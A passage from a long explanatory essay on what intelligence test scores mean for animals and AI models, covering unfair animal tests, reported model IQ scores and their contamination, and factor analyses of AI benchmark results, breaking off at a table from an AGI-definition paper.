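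Mice have more trouble learning this than rats do. *Rodent models in neuroscience research* describes a similar experiment in a dry maze, where the difference between rats and mice disappeared. The pool results alone therefore don't show that rats have better spatial memory, let alone that they are more intelligent. Wild rats dig burrows near water and spend a lot of time swimming, while mice avoid water when they can. Differences among the mice in the pool were also mostly not about memory. The biggest influence was how much a mouse kept to the wall, which doesn't help it find a platform in open water.

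The pool looked like a test of memory to the people who designed it, but it was also a test of how an animal feels about getting wet. (Matzel's battery included a water maze too, which is one reason the checks on swimming speed and fear were necessary.)

Other tasks have flaws that are harder to see. Memory tests often let a monkey choose between two containers, and many monkeys are content to guess, since a guess earns the reward half the time. With more containers, the same monkeys try harder and remember more. In marmosets and their relatives, females have outperformed males at solving problems, but the males spent more of the session watching for danger. When researchers counted only the trials on which the males were paying attention, the males did as well as the females. Primate species also differ in how finely they can grip and how well they see depth, so a tool task favours some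 species for reasons other than intelligence.

Joseph Glick could ask the Kpelle farmers how a fool would sort the objects, but a researcher testing a mouse has to guess what went wrong and change the apparatus.

### Macphail's challenge

In 1982 the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had ruled out sensory, physical and motivational differences, which he called "contextual variables", as the explanation for any apparent difference in intelligence between vertebrate species. Until somebody did, he proposed to assume that all these species were equally intelligent. On this view, a goldfish does worse than a chimpanzee only because the tests suit it less well.

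This claim has proved surprisingly hard to refute, although most people find it absurd and Locurto admits that refuting it looks easy. To show that one species is really worse at a task, a researcher would have to repeat the task with sights, smells and textures, at different levels of hunger and with different rewards, and find that the species still did worse. Locurto doubts that anyone will do so much work for each comparison.

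Burkart and colleagues suggest a shortcut called reversal learning. An animal first learns that a blue cup holds food and a yellow cup doesn't. Once it chooses correctly nearly every time, the experimenter switches the food to the yellow cup and measures how long the animal takes to adjust. Every species has to master the first step before the real test begins, so poor eyesight or a weak grip should matter less. Results on this task were also the most closely associated with Deaner's general factor. Shuker and colleagues aren't convinced that reversal learning avoids the problem, and it clearly doesn't remove all of it. A hungrier animal may persist longer with the old cup, or give it up sooner, for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

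Macphail was right to demand that researchers rule out unfair tests, and the mice in the pool show why. But his assumption is hard to disprove, because any success counts as evidence of ability while any failure can be blamed on the apparatus. After a species has failed twenty versions of a task that all seemed fair, it is more reasonable to conclude that the species can't do the task.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, agree with Macphail in finding no difference in kind among nonhuman vertebrates, but they think species differ in degree. The main difference, in their view, is how far a tester has to allow for contextual variables before the animal succeeds. This makes more sense as a difference in intelligence if an animal that needs less allowance is better able to apply what it knows under unfamiliar conditions, which is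 close to what people ordinarily mean by the word. Without that interpretation, the criterion can seem to define intelligence as being easy to test.

Newer batteries remove some of the unfairness by testing animals without disturbing them. *A comprehensive and standardized pipeline for automated profiling of higher cognition* (2025) describes 11 tasks for mice living in automated cages, which record each attempt to get a drink. Three separate groups of female mice learned all 11 tasks, apart from a few individuals that each failed a single task. No mouse has to swim, and the many attempts should reduce the influence of one bad day. *Individual differences in sociocognitive traits in semi‐free‐ranging rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* warns that researchers who test an animal only once can mistake hunger, motivation or reactions to anything new for ability. The cages still favour thirsty mice,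 and they don't help researchers compare mice with ravens.

### One parrot

Some of the most striking evidence of animal intelligence can't satisfy Boring's condition, because it comes from one or two individuals. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common or didn't differ. The parrot later used the word, without further training, when she asked which of two equal-sized objects was bigger, and later still when she asked about a number of objects that wasn't present in a collection. In her commentary on the 2017 review, Pepperberg offers this kind of transfer as evidence of general intelligence in birds.

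We can't calculate a correlation from a single parrot, because a correlation needs many animals that differ from one another. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that a general factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one individual is. If a species consisted of identical animals that could all solve every problem we gave them, their scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no general factor and, by Boring's rule, we could never show that they had taken an intelligence test.

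## What does it mean when an AI model gets an IQ score?

Unlike a mouse, a computer program can take the Stanford-Binet, and programmers have been giving human intelligence tests to their programs since the 1960s. By Boring's definition, a program that does well on the test is intelligent, because it has the capacity to do well on it. Hardly anybody drew this conclusion about the early programs, and the reasons for holding back also apply to the IQs that people now report for AI models.

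### A program of 960 lines

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved a common type of test question, "Figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five?" Evans supplied each figure as a list of lines and curves. The program grouped them into shapes, worked out what would turn A into B, and looked for the answer that a similar rule would produce from C. If A is a triangle inside a circle and B is the circle alone, the rule is to remove the inner shape. Bringsjord and Schimanski, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, call ANALOGY the largest program written up to then in Lisp, the main language of early AI research.

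Forty years later, a much smaller program could do well on whole tests. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, which had about 960 lines of code and relied on simple tricks for familiar kinds of question, such as continuing a series of numbers. Its average IQ over a dozen tests was 96, which is ordinary for a person, though its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5.

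A person who averages 96 on IQ tests can almost certainly hold a conversation, follow a recipe and find the way home. Sanghi and Dowe's program had the same average but could only answer test questions. This one counterexample refutes the rule that anything with an ordinary person's score has an ordinary person's abilities. It doesn't discredit the tests as tests of people, because no person works like a 960-line program of tricks. It also doesn't show that every program with a good score is equally limited.

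A strict follower of Boring would have to say that this program was about as intelligent as the average person. The follower could avoid this conclusion by restricting the definition to humans, but would then need a reason to do so. The obvious reason is that the program lacked something that people with the same score have, but the definition excludes anything the score doesn't reflect.

The number series raise another difficulty. Strictly speaking, any number can come next, because some formula will always fit, so the "right" answer is the one that people find simplest. According to Gizmag, test makers wouldn't accept the series 2, 7, 1, 8, which continues with 2 as the digits of the mathematical constant *e*, because it tests knowledge rather than reasoning. Claes Strannegård's group at the University of Gothenburg wrote a program that scored 150 on number series. The group built a model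 of how people find patterns into the program, because it needed, among other things, a human sense of which patterns are obvious.

### Detterman's challenge

Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed defining AI as the effort to build machines that do well on all established tests of intelligence and mental ability. They admitted that this might seem "preposterously narrow", but answered that many tests are richer than people think, and they included tests of, for example, creativity and mechanical skill. The proposal is better than it first seems, since a programmer can write tricks for number series but would struggle to write them for every test psychologists have devised. The computer scientist Dimiter Dobrev later offered a simpler version, in which a program counts as AI if its test score passes a chosen value.

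In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, responded by offering to have the journal's board assemble a new battery of intelligence tests that would give a computer "an actual IQ score". Programmers could know in advance what kinds of test to expect at the first level of the challenge but not at the second, and Detterman thought only a machine that passed the second level would be truly intelligent. He doubted anyone would take up the challenge soon.

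Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody already had, in 2003. They agreed with Detterman that the thinking behind IQ tests is a better basis for judging machines than chess or a quiz show, which each require only one specialised skill. But the 960-line program had shown that ordinary IQ tests could be too easy for a machine, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Detterman's second level deals with part of this problem by using kinds of questions the programmers haven't seen, so they can't write tricks for them. This condition is harder to enforce for today's language models, because their training data includes much of the public internet and probably nearly every kind of test question.

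### What a score of 136 says

The best-known IQs for current models come from Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. It gives models two sets of puzzles. One is the public online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, which has 35 matrix puzzles. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* explains that Lott keeps the other set offline so that its puzzles can't end up in training data. In July 2026, several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline set and Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 130, according to the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

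An IQ of 136 is (136 − 100) / 15 = 2.4 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, about 99.2% of people score lower, so roughly one person in 120 scores at least that high. The score means the model solved about as many of these puzzles as a person with that IQ would.

It isn't even clear who the other 119 people are. An IQ is a rank within a norm group, and CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* criticized Tracking AI in April 2025 for not explaining how it converts answers into IQs. This is a serious gap for puzzles that hardly anyone has seen. The public test has a known conversion, but people take it anonymously on a website, and Mensa Norway directs anyone who wants a controlled test elsewhere. Pearson, by contrast, matched its sample for the WAIS-5 to the census.

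The bottom of the scale is stranger. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott reported that GPT-4 had averaged 13 right answers out of 35 on the public test, which is an IQ of 85. Mensa Norway gives no scores below that, so he extended the scale downwards at three points per question. With six options per question, guessing produces 35/6, or 5.83, right answers on average:

85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) ≈ 63.5

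An ordinary die, thrown once for each question, therefore has an IQ of 63.5. Nobody would send it to a special school.

The test also has a maximum score, which is 85 + 3 × 22 = 151 if each question is worth three points all the way up. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports that the model averaged 150 on the public test in the spring of 2026, higher than 99.96% of people. By this estimate, it made almost no mistakes, so even a much better model could hardly have scored higher.

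We could use an IQ of 136 to predict more about a person than how well they solve puzzles. If test scores correlate 0.31 with job performance, as Sackett's team estimates, people with an IQ of 136 should perform on average 0.31 × 2.4 = 0.74 standard deviations above the mean, or better than about 77% of people in the same job. But researchers calculated that correlation from human employees. Applying it to GPT-5.6 requires assuming that abilities correlate in models as they do in people.

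### Has the model seen the puzzles?

A test taker who has already memorised the answers can get a high score without reasoning. People gain about four IQ points from taking a test again, but a language model may have met a public puzzle, its answer and several explanations of it many times during training. The difference between the public and offline scores gives some idea of how much this matters. CryptoSlate reported these figures in April 2025:

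| Model | Public test | Offline set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |

GPT-4o scored about as well as an ordinary person on the public test, but on the offline set it did about as well as the die, if the two scales are comparable.

GPT-4o lost more than three times as many points as Llama 4 Maverick on the offline puzzles. If those puzzles were simply harder, all the models should have lost a similar number, so the difference suggests that some models got more help from familiar material than others did. This isn't proof, because Tracking AI published no margins of error and a score near the guessing level is mostly luck.

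By July 2026 the best offline score had risen to 136, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation for high scores. Familiarity with the types of puzzle could still contribute. Matrix puzzles use a small set of rules, and a model that has seen thousands of published examples has had more practice than any child. CryptoSlate notes that Lott's site accepts that such indirect exposure is possible.

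The best offline score rose by 20 points in fifteen months, a gain that took Dutch conscripts thirty years. By Gulliksen's rule, this counts in favour of the test if the models' other work has improved too, and it has. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 set a record on a benchmark of professional tasks and did better than people on a test of operating a computer. So the rise in IQ scores is probably part of a real and much broader improvement. But the evidence for that improvement comes from the other results, which make the IQ scores almost unnecessary.

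### Other routes to the same answer

Intelligence tests for people can include tasks with little practical value, such as repeating eight digits. Psychologists test digit span because human short-term memory is limited, and people who remember more digits also tend to reason better. The two abilities are unrelated in a tape recorder, which can repeat eight thousand digits but cannot reason at all.

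Language models have a similar advantage with words. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes how a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of an older edition of the Wechsler adult test in 2023. It scored a verbal IQ of 155, yet it couldn't answer "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?" Any person with a verbal IQ of 155 would get this right. Current models do too, but the example shows that in 2023 the score didn't have its usual meaning. The Wechsler test doesn't include such questions because its makers could assume that anyone able to define difficult words could answer them.

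An IQ score can also make a model look less capable than it is. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a post on an online forum, lists the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939, among recent AI achievements in mathematics. One person in 120 has an IQ of at least 136, and almost none of them could have disproved the conjecture.

Psychologists would call this a problem of measurement invariance, meaning whether a test measures the same ability in the same way in different groups. Invariance failed even between generations of people, who had the same kind of brain. Nobody has shown that it holds between people and language models, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first defining the shared ability.

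The format of a test makes an AI model's IQ score harder to interpret. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking would have done badly on conventional intelligence tests because his illness left him able to respond only slowly and in a few ways. It would be absurd to conclude that he lacked intelligence, and the examiner should instead let him answer in a different way.

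Lott made a similar adjustment for GPT-4. It had failed the matrix tests, but its answers sometimes contained sound logic about a picture it had misread, so he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw it. That raised GPT-4 from unscorable to 85. But the descriptions may also have made the puzzles easier, whereas Hawking would have answered the same questions as everyone else. Part of the difficulty of a matrix puzzle is noticing which features matter, and somebody who writes "two black circles above a white square" has already chosen to mention number, colour, shape and position.

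Whether a model reads the puzzles as text or sees them as images now makes less difference to its score. In April 2025 CryptoSlate found that o1 Pro scored 122 on the public test when it read the puzzles as text and only 86 when it saw them as images. In July 2026 the version of GPT-5.6 that works from images scored 136, the same as the other versions.

### Asking again

Adults who take a Wechsler test twice get much the same IQ, and without that stability it would make no sense to talk about a person's IQ. Models are less stable in some ways that matter for tests and in others that people never face.

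In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which asks simple everyday questions repeatedly with slight changes. The best models solved almost every type of question at least once, but none of the 18 models got everything right every time, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026). This standard is strict, because a test taker who is right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake, and few people would meet it either. But a person who answers an easy question correctly can usually answer it again when it is slightly reworded, so psychologists don't bother to ask twice, whereas one right answer from a model is weaker evidence that it will get the reworded question right.

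Scores also depend on how the model is set up. PsyPost describes a chatbot that could run in three modes and did worst in the "balanced" one, which was supposed to combine precision with creativity. Its scores also changed when the researchers had other AI programs criticise its answers before it tried again, and the change depended on which programs they used.

An even larger difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to discover the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the organisers connected it to the puzzles with their standard software and 99.9% with a different connection, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but again only with the non-standard connection, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are correct, but they belong to different combinations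 of model and software, and an examiner has to decide which combination counts as the test-taker. With people, this question comes up only over minor matters, such as whether to allow a calculator.

### Seventeen models and a sexism test

A careful check of whether human tests measure the same thing in machines as in people looked at attitudes rather than intelligence. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then compared each model's answers with its behaviour on related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to black and white people moving to an American city (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (morality).

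Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as 150 human volunteers did. Reversing the answer options, so that the list began with "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", changed many more answers. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, where choosing at random among the six options would have kept about 17%. Even replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt changed up to a quarter of the answers for most models, though some of that is the ordinary randomness in a model's output.

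Scores on the questionnaires were related as theory and studies of people would predict. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores didn't match the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it filled reference letters for women with phrases such as "warm and generous spirit", a kind of praise that can hurt a candidate for a management job.

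With only 17 models, chance could easily shift any of these correlations by 0.25, and Jung and colleagues used just one task to judge each attitude. Even so, if they had checked the questionnaires only against one another, as testers have often done with intelligence tests, they would have concluded that the questionnaires were sound.

It is less clear how far this applies to IQ. A company can train its model to disagree with sexist statements, and the model may then do so on a questionnaire without changing how it writes letters. But it can't solve a matrix puzzle by giving the socially acceptable answer. An ability test is therefore harder to pass without some relevant ability, although the 960-line program shows how narrow that ability can be.

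### The case for human tests

Jung and colleagues also explain why anyone would want to use human tests on models. The tests come with a theory of what they measure, researchers have spent decades checking them, and everyone can give them in the same way. If they worked, a short questionnaire could replace a large and expensive benchmark. IQ tests also put people and machines on one scale, which is why journalists like them. Testers designed them to sample a wide range of abilities, which matters because a program can become world champion at chess and be useless at everything else.

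Tom Sühr and colleagues rejected the use of human tests on AI in a 2025 paper whose title begins *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They argue that a human test is calibrated on a particular human population, so reading a model's result as a measurement of a human trait mistakes the kind of thing being measured. They want researchers to build tests specifically for AI. Jung and colleagues propose a milder change, which is to keep the psychological theory but replace the questionnaires with tasks close to what people use models for.

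Sühr's group is right about the interpretation. Saying "GPT-5.6 has an IQ of 136" leads people to assume everything they would assume about a person with that score, and much of it is false. This is a reason to drop the label, but the puzzles are as useful as before. The best models went from failing most of a set of unpublished puzzles to solving nearly all of them. That progress is worth knowing about, and researchers can report it as a number of right answers.

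The checks that psychologists run on people are harder to repeat on models, partly because it isn't obvious what would count as a sample. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual. Other researchers have asked a single model to play many characters and treated each character as an individual. Two groups ran factor analyses on models' answers to personality tests and found factors that looked arbitrary and didn't match the human ones. Intelligence tests may work better, since they are scored on right answers rather than self-descriptions. To find out, researchers would have to give many different models many different tasks and see whether the models that do well on some also do well on the rest, as Spearman did with schoolboys.

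## Do AI models have a general factor of their own?

Spearman's method requires only a table of scores, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. When researchers apply it to AI, each row is a model and each column is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. They correlate the columns and look for factors. Samples can be large because websites publish scores for thousands of models. The tests can also be long, because a model can answer ten thousand questions without boredom affecting its answers.

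Researchers who look for a general factor in AI models' test scores nearly always find a strong one, but it is hard to interpret because models differ in age, size and budget, and each of these can make all the scores rise together.

### Stronger than in people

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Many were near-copies, because anyone can take a published model, train it a little more and upload the result under a new name. Ilić and Gignac weeded these out until 591 were left. (The results were much the same when they weeded less strictly.)

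The 12 tests represented four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll map: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. In one reasoning question, a woman has a bucket and a dog is running around to avoid a bath, and the model has to predict what is most likely to happen next. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

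However, the four broad abilities didn't appear. The structure Ilić and Gignac planned gave impossible results, including negative variances. In their final version, only the reading and knowledge tests formed a group beneath the general factor.

Part of the factor's strength comes from the choice of tests. The typical test had 300 questions, so its scores contained little of the noise that lowers correlations, though the tests with 52 questions or fewer still correlated 0.63 on average. The battery was also narrow, with nothing on spatial ability, memory or speed, and similar tests tend to correlate more strongly. But in people, even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate only 0.55 to 0.60 with one another.

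A general factor can be strong even when the models perform poorly. The average model in the sample solved 18% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a system has already learned. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence favours achievement, because a test of intelligence must use problems that are new to the test-taker.

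Later studies of newer models found factors at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks, and all ten loaded above 0.76 on one factor. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a factor that explains an even larger share of the variance across five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

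| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

A more varied set of tests gave a weaker general factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers tasks such as operating a computer, playing a factory-building game and answering questions about videos. The largest component captured about half of the variation in scores, which is within the range found in people.

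Ilić and Gignac took the correlations as a sign that models may share some general efficiency in solving problems. Haznitrama and colleagues concluded from theirs that many benchmarks measure the same thing and that the field needs different ones. Both sets of correlations are consistent with either interpretation.

### Old models and new ones

Suppose that, among models of the same generation, scores on a law benchmark are unrelated to scores on a coding benchmark. Each generation has four models. By the standards of their time, one is good at neither law nor code, one only at code, one only at law, and one at both. Each cell below gives a model's law score followed by its code score, both invented.

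| Generation | Neither | Code only | Law only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20, 20 | 20, 30 | 30, 20 | 30, 30 |
| Middle | 50, 50 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 | 60, 60 |
| New | 80, 80 | 80, 90 | 90, 80 | 90, 90 |

Within any generation the correlation is exactly 0, since a model's law score doesn't help anyone guess its code score. Now pool all 12 models. The generations average 25, 55 and 85 on both benchmarks, and these averages have a variance of 600. The variance within each generation is only 25. So

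r = 600 / (600 + 25) = 0.96

Five benchmarks like these would produce a general factor that accounts for 97% of the variance, more than any study has found in real models, but the factor would measure only how recently each model was built.

Psychologists have the same problem with children. In a school with pupils from 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies. IQ scores avoid this by comparing a child only with others of the same age. Most factor analyses of AI models don't make a similar correction.

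Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as for those in the same subject (0.79). It warns that these correlations may be high partly because some benchmarks cover a very wide range of models. For example, a benchmark from the evaluator METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

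Krakauer checked how much release date matters. It alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date, every correlation was still positive, but the general factor's share had fallen from 90% to 77%. So, unlike with the invented models, some of the correlation between real models' scores has another source. Subtracting the date doesn't remove the full effect of model size, though. Companies often sell a large model and a cheap small one at the same time, and the large one will usually do better on everything.

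Developers build each model to beat earlier ones, which is another reason to doubt that models can be treated like a sample of people. Krakauer points out that developers also train on overlapping collections of text and tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Shared text can't produce correlations if every model gets the same amount of it. But a developer who collects more text will probably get more legal text and more code, and one with a large budget can prepare a model for every famous benchmark. The scores will then rise together even if the skills have nothing in common.

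### Has the factor been shrinking?

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a fall in the general factor's share when one looks at each period separately. These are the figures for a battery of four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then began to specialise, some in models that reason at length before answering and others in code or tool use. This is plausible, but the figure of 64% is hardly evidence for it, because with only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically produce a largest factor accounting for around 60% of the variance. Krakauer concedes that the sample is too small for a statistical test.

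There is slightly more evidence for the earlier decline. On the five-benchmark battery, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer calls this "real architectural divergence". But two benchmarks that correlate 0.9 in one sample of seven could easily correlate 0.7 in another. The second period was also shorter, at six months rather than a year. Models released closer together probably differ less in general ability, and a narrower range lowers correlations, as it did among Thurstone's university students.

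Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer took this as a sign of trade-offs, in which a model gets better at one kind of task at the expense of another. Most of this is forced by the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so each model's leftovers have to add up to about zero. A model that is above its general level on some benchmarks must be below it on others, and with five benchmarks the leftover correlations have to average about

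−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

The pattern may still mean something, since competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and short programming problems. But the negative average would have appeared even without trade-offs.

Better data will be hard to get for these benchmarks. More than half of the cells in Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks are empty, partly because developers stop reporting an old benchmark once their models get nearly everything right. By then the scores vary too little to correlate, so the general factor disappears from the data even though the models have lost no ability.

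### Is it only size?

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and researchers can predict part of the improvement with formulas called scaling laws. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its score on the general factor they identified, with the steepest gains below about ten billion parameters.

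Kearns (2025) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The thesis analyses 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average person. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, keeping track of objects as people swap them, and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce.

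An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns subtracted from each score the part predicted by the model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

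Size clearly makes the factor stronger. But the correlation is still 0.48 after removing the effect of size, about the same as psychologists find in people, so Kearns goes too far in calling the factor "illusory". And if larger networks really do reason better, then size is a cause of the ability, and removing its effect also removes some of the ability.

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, doesn't remove size but builds it in. It gives each AI model five capabilities, each of which depends partly on size:

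capability = w × log(size) + remainder

The weight w differs from one capability to another. Because of the logarithm, doubling a model's size adds the same amount to a capability whether the model was small or large. A score on a task depends on a weighted sum of the capabilities, plus an error specific to that task. An S-shaped curve turns the result into a percentage, since a model can't score above 100% and gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

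No factor dominates in this model, where the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One is linked to counting and simple parsing, another to sarcasm and common sense, and the smallest to keeping track of many steps, which mostly the largest models can do. The dominant factor broke up because of the S-shaped curve, although Kearns credits the inclusion of size. A version Kearns fitted with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, with 41%, 37% and 14% for the three largest factors.

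The fit doesn't settle the matter either. Here are the two versions with the curve:

| Measure of fit | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |

CFI and RMSEA reflect how well the model reproduces the pattern in the scores, and both get slightly worse when size is included. AIC improves when a model makes the data more probable and worsens with each extra number estimated. By that standard, including size is worth the added complexity.

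Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict scores on a new task. Kearns held out one of the 19 tasks, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to estimate how the capabilities relate to the held-out task, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that summarises the scores with principal components and doesn't account for error in individual tasks.

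Chance could easily explain this apparent improvement. The structured model did better on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often 18% of the time. About 70% of the model's overall advantage came from a single task on the order of events, and Kearns's own test gives a p-value of 0.637.

The most informative result is the error of 3.561 from predicting scores from model size alone. Both methods that used scores on other tasks had far smaller errors. If the models' scores had nothing in common except the effect of size, knowing a model's scores on 18 tasks would add little to knowing its size.

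### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, as in Spearman's theory, a single ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. The general factor then measures how much effort and money developers put into a model. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

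Thomson's sampling theory, another account of the human factor, fits language models rather well, since each benchmark presumably draws on many facts and tricks that a model has picked up from text, and different benchmarks will need some of the same ones. But Thomson assumed that having one such element didn't make a person more likely to have another. A longer training run on more text gives a model more of nearly all these facts and tricks, so scores on different benchmarks should correlate more strongly across models than overlap alone would produce.

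If mutualism is right, learning one skill during training makes others easier to learn. Practice with code might help a model learn logic, for example. Correlations should then be weak early in training and grow later. Process overlap theory suggests looking for bottlenecks, such as following instructions or reading a long question. A model that often misreads the answer options will do badly on all 19 of Kearns's tasks, whatever else it can do.

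Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world. The second-largest component in its analysis was barely distinguishable from chance, but the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Relative to their general level, these models did well at operating computers and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the improvement apparently didn't carry over to everything else. This isn't strong evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but a single ability wouldn't produce this pattern.

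Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models matrix puzzles, which are a standard measure of general reasoning in people, as images. The models' scores were almost unrelated to their average on 11 other benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. Noise probably doesn't fully explain this, because the same scores correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, though only six models had taken both. Ten models are far too few to be sure, and the models may have had trouble reading the images. Still, Boring wanted to use correlations to decide which tasks count as intelligence tests, and by that rule a programming benchmark would qualify for these models but Raven's matrix puzzles would not.

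Epoch AI suggests testing whether the general factor is deep by giving models an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. If their scores still follow the factor, it probably is. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

An experiment would be more convincing, and researchers can run experiments on models that they couldn't run on children. They could train many copies of a small model, keeping size, date and budget the same, and give a randomly chosen half extra practice with code. If the extra practice improved only coding, that would favour the contingent world. If it improved other skills too, the size of each gain would help to distinguish Spearman's theory from mutualism. A rise in one general ability should raise every benchmark score in proportion to its loading, whereas under mutualism logic might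 improve a lot and history hardly at all. Testing saved copies from different stages of training would also show whether the correlations were there from the beginning or grew as the skills developed.

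## What does a score mean when general AI is defined by a battery of tests?

Researchers can decide in advance which abilities a generally intelligent machine should have and test for them, instead of searching for a general factor. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, often means an AI with roughly the all-round ability of a person, but people don't agree on what would count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means the system is an AGI. Its list of abilities comes from human intelligence testing, so its definition is related to Boring's.

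### Ten abilities, ten points each

The paper has 33 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the CHC map of human abilities. They first define AGI informally as AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". To make this measurable, they adapt ten broad abilities from CHC, make each worth 10 points, and test OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

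| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
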